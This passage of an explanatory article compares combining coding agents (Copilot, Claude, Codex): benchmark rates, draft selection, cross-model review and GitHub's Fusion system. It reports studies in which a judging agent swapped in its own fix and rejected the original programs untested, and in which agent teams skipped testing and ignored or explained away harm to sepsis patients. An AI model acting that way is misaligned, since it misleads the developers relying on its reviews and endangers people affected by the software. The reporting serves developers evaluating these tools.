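- **July 2026, compiler work:** Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, led in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026). With GPT-5.4, it succeeded within three attempts on 79% of the tasks.
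- **July 2026, programming contests:** Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% of 116 problems, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, report.

The ranking depends on the task, and newer models have replaced all those listed here. When GitHub ran the same models in different harnesses, success rates hardly differed, so a new model could easily change the ranking again. None of these tests compared Copilot, Claude and Codex with each other on GitHub's servers.

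### What extra attempts can add

If each of the three agents fixes 70% of a team's bugs and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail on a given bug is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. At least one draft would then work for 97.3% of the bugs.

The developer still has to find it. All three drafts work for 34.3% of the bugs, where any choice is fine. For the other 63%, some drafts work and some don't. If she picks a working one in 80% of those cases, she ends up with this share of fixed bugs:

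```
34.3% + 0.8 × 63% = 84.7%
```

The agents' failures will be partly related, because an unclear issue or a missing test can mislead all of them. The table adds two cases with more overlap. In the middle row, every agent fails on the same 20% of the bugs, and their failures on the rest are unrelated.

| How the failures overlap | Picks at random | Picks well in 80% of mixed cases | Always picks a working draft |
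|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 70% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| 20% of bugs defeat every agent | 70% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| All three fail on the same bugs | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Picking a draft at random gains nothing in any row, and when the agents are unequal it can do worse than using the best agent alone. If one agent fixes 80% of the bugs and the other two fix 60% each, a random pick fixes 67% on average.

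### Experiments with several attempts

Different agents fail on different bugs. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single system solved 396 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real GitHub issues. Several systems together solved 443, counting each problem that at least one of them solved. On 300 problems in several programming languages, the best system solved 218 and seven models together solved 263.

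In the security study from March, for example, Claude Code failed to repair an infinite loop in ZooKeeper, a program for coordinating servers, because it stopped checking too soon. A system built from several GPT-5 agents repaired it, though that system did worse overall.

These totals assume that someone always picks a working fix. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) measured how much a real selection method achieves, using eight attempts at each of 500 problems:

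| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best single run | 343 (68.6%) |
| Eight attempts, automatic selection | 376 (75.2%) |
| Eight attempts, perfect selection | 408 (81.6%) |

Automatic selection achieved about half of the possible gain. Running eight times as many attempts solved 33 more problems, which may be worthwhile for a serious bug but not for a typo.

The selection method worked better when it ran the tests from one attempt on the code from the others, and a developer can do the same. In the invented postage example, Claude's test of the basket page would have failed on both Copilot's and Codex's drafts. The developer would still have to read the failures, because Claude also renamed a function, and a test that calls the new name would fail on the other drafts even if they were correct.

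More attempts also give developers more code to read. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) collected 100 candidate programs per problem from ten models, then tested ways of choosing ten of them, on the grounds that developers are unlikely to look at more.

### Can another model choose the best draft?

A model that judges the drafts would save the developer reading time, but recent experiments suggest its judgments may be unreliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs. The programs came in pairs, one correct and one wrong, that answered the same request. Claude models and some others accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers judged both programs correctly in only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

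Those programs were wrong because they relied on false assumptions, which may be especially hard to spot from the code. Running tests gives a judge more evidence, if it uses them properly. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gave a coding agent 300 short programs to judge and let it run code. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones.

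According to the logs, the agent used commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix, ran only the fix, and then rejected the original. A developer who asks one agent to judge another's draft should therefore tell it to run the draft unchanged and show the output.

Models are more useful for finding specific bugs that a person can then check. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on bugs from real pull requests. The model's five most important comments covered 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge and 64% of those that the reviewers had missed and that were found only afterwards. The model did worse on large company projects, where a bug was less often visible in the changed lines.

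### Claude reviewing Codex, and the reverse

In their July experiment, Xiang and colleagues also had Claude and Codex review each other's code. One agent wrote a program, then a second one read it and either kept it or submitted a corrected version. The reviewer couldn't run anything.

| Who wrote the program | No review | Claude reviewed | Codex reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
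| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review fixed 26 of Codex's programs and broke five, while Codex's review fixed three of Claude's and broke 13. This suggests that a weaker reviewer can do more harm than good when it is allowed to rewrite good code.

Codex gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own work and 18.1 from Claude's review, so a different company's model helped more but was not essential. This matters on GitHub because the agent that writes a pull request and the bot that reviews it often come from the same company. Li and colleagues found that Copilot's review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests.

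In the experiment, Codex with Claude as reviewer cost 44 cents per problem, while Claude alone cost 23 cents and solved two more problems. If a developer already knows which agent is better at a kind of task, having that agent write the code may be cheaper than having it repair another agent's code.

The experiment used short, self-contained contest problems and two models that are now out of date, so it doesn't justify making "Claude reviews Codex" a permanent rule. A comment on a pull request is safer than the experiment's set-up, because the developer can ignore bad advice before it changes the code.

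### HydraFusion and Copilot Fusion

GitHub has tested a more selective way of combining models. In September 2026, GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* presented a system that chooses one of three procedures for each task:

- **Single:** one model does the whole task.
- **Cascade:** a cheaper model tries first. An automatic check either accepts its answer or passes the task to a stronger model.
- **Critique:** one model writes a draft, a model from another family criticises it without changing any files, and the first model revises its draft once.

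GitHub used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as baselines on three benchmarks. Every system had the same tasks, tools and limits, and all the models used medium reasoning effort. The cost estimates include every draft, review and retry. GitHub's summary gives these results relative to Opus 5:

| Benchmark | Success rate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1, tasks in a terminal | 4.9 points higher | 67% lower |
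| DeepSWE, changes to large projects | 1.5 points lower | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench, based on real Copilot sessions | 0.1 points lower | 65% lower |

The saving is more impressive than the change in quality, which was close to zero on two of the three benchmarks. GitHub tested its own product and reported the best version it found. It had also tuned the system repeatedly on the same three benchmarks, so results on new work could be worse. CheckpointBench is an internal test, so outsiders would find that result hard to repeat.

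The Terminal-Bench 4.1 result for Copilot Fusion, the later version of HydraFusion, is somewhat better evidence because the leaderboard is public and every entry follows the same rules. GitHub reported that Fusion cost 57% less than Opus 5.5 and 88% less than Fable 5.2. But GitHub still chose which result to announce, and it changed the mix of models in Fusion on the same day.

These results support combining models, but not assigning every issue to three agents. Fusion calls a second model only when it predicts a benefit, so it can cost less than one expensive model. It also gives the developer a single set of changes, so she never sees the rejected alternatives and can't learn from them as she did from Claude's draft in the postage example. She needs separate pull requests or VS Code's Compare Models to do that.

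### Why agents in a team may check less

Dividing one job among several agents carries a different risk. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine. A manager agent split the job into eight parts, one for each coder. All nine ran the same Claude model and shared a folder, but the coders couldn't message each other.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

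With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two Opus models, but only one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result on one job doesn't show that a team will be careful on another.

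The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often. When an agent on a team noticed harm, it was more likely to ignore the harm, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. A statistical analysis linked 84% of the gap to differences in testing, noticing harm and fixing it. This explanation fit the news recommender less well.

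Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file.

Three agents that each receive the whole postage issue, rather than a part of it, are more like the single agent in the experiment. The study gives no reason to think that they would check less because the others are working on the same issue.

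The risk is greater if a developer divides a larger feature among the agents. Suppose she asks Copilot to add new weight limits per country to the checkout, Claude to the warehouse labels, and Codex to the basket page. Each agent could test its own part and leave an error where the parts meet. She should have one agent test a complete order, or test one herself. The effect could be much larger or smaller than in the study, which tested only Claude models on jobs with conflicting goals.
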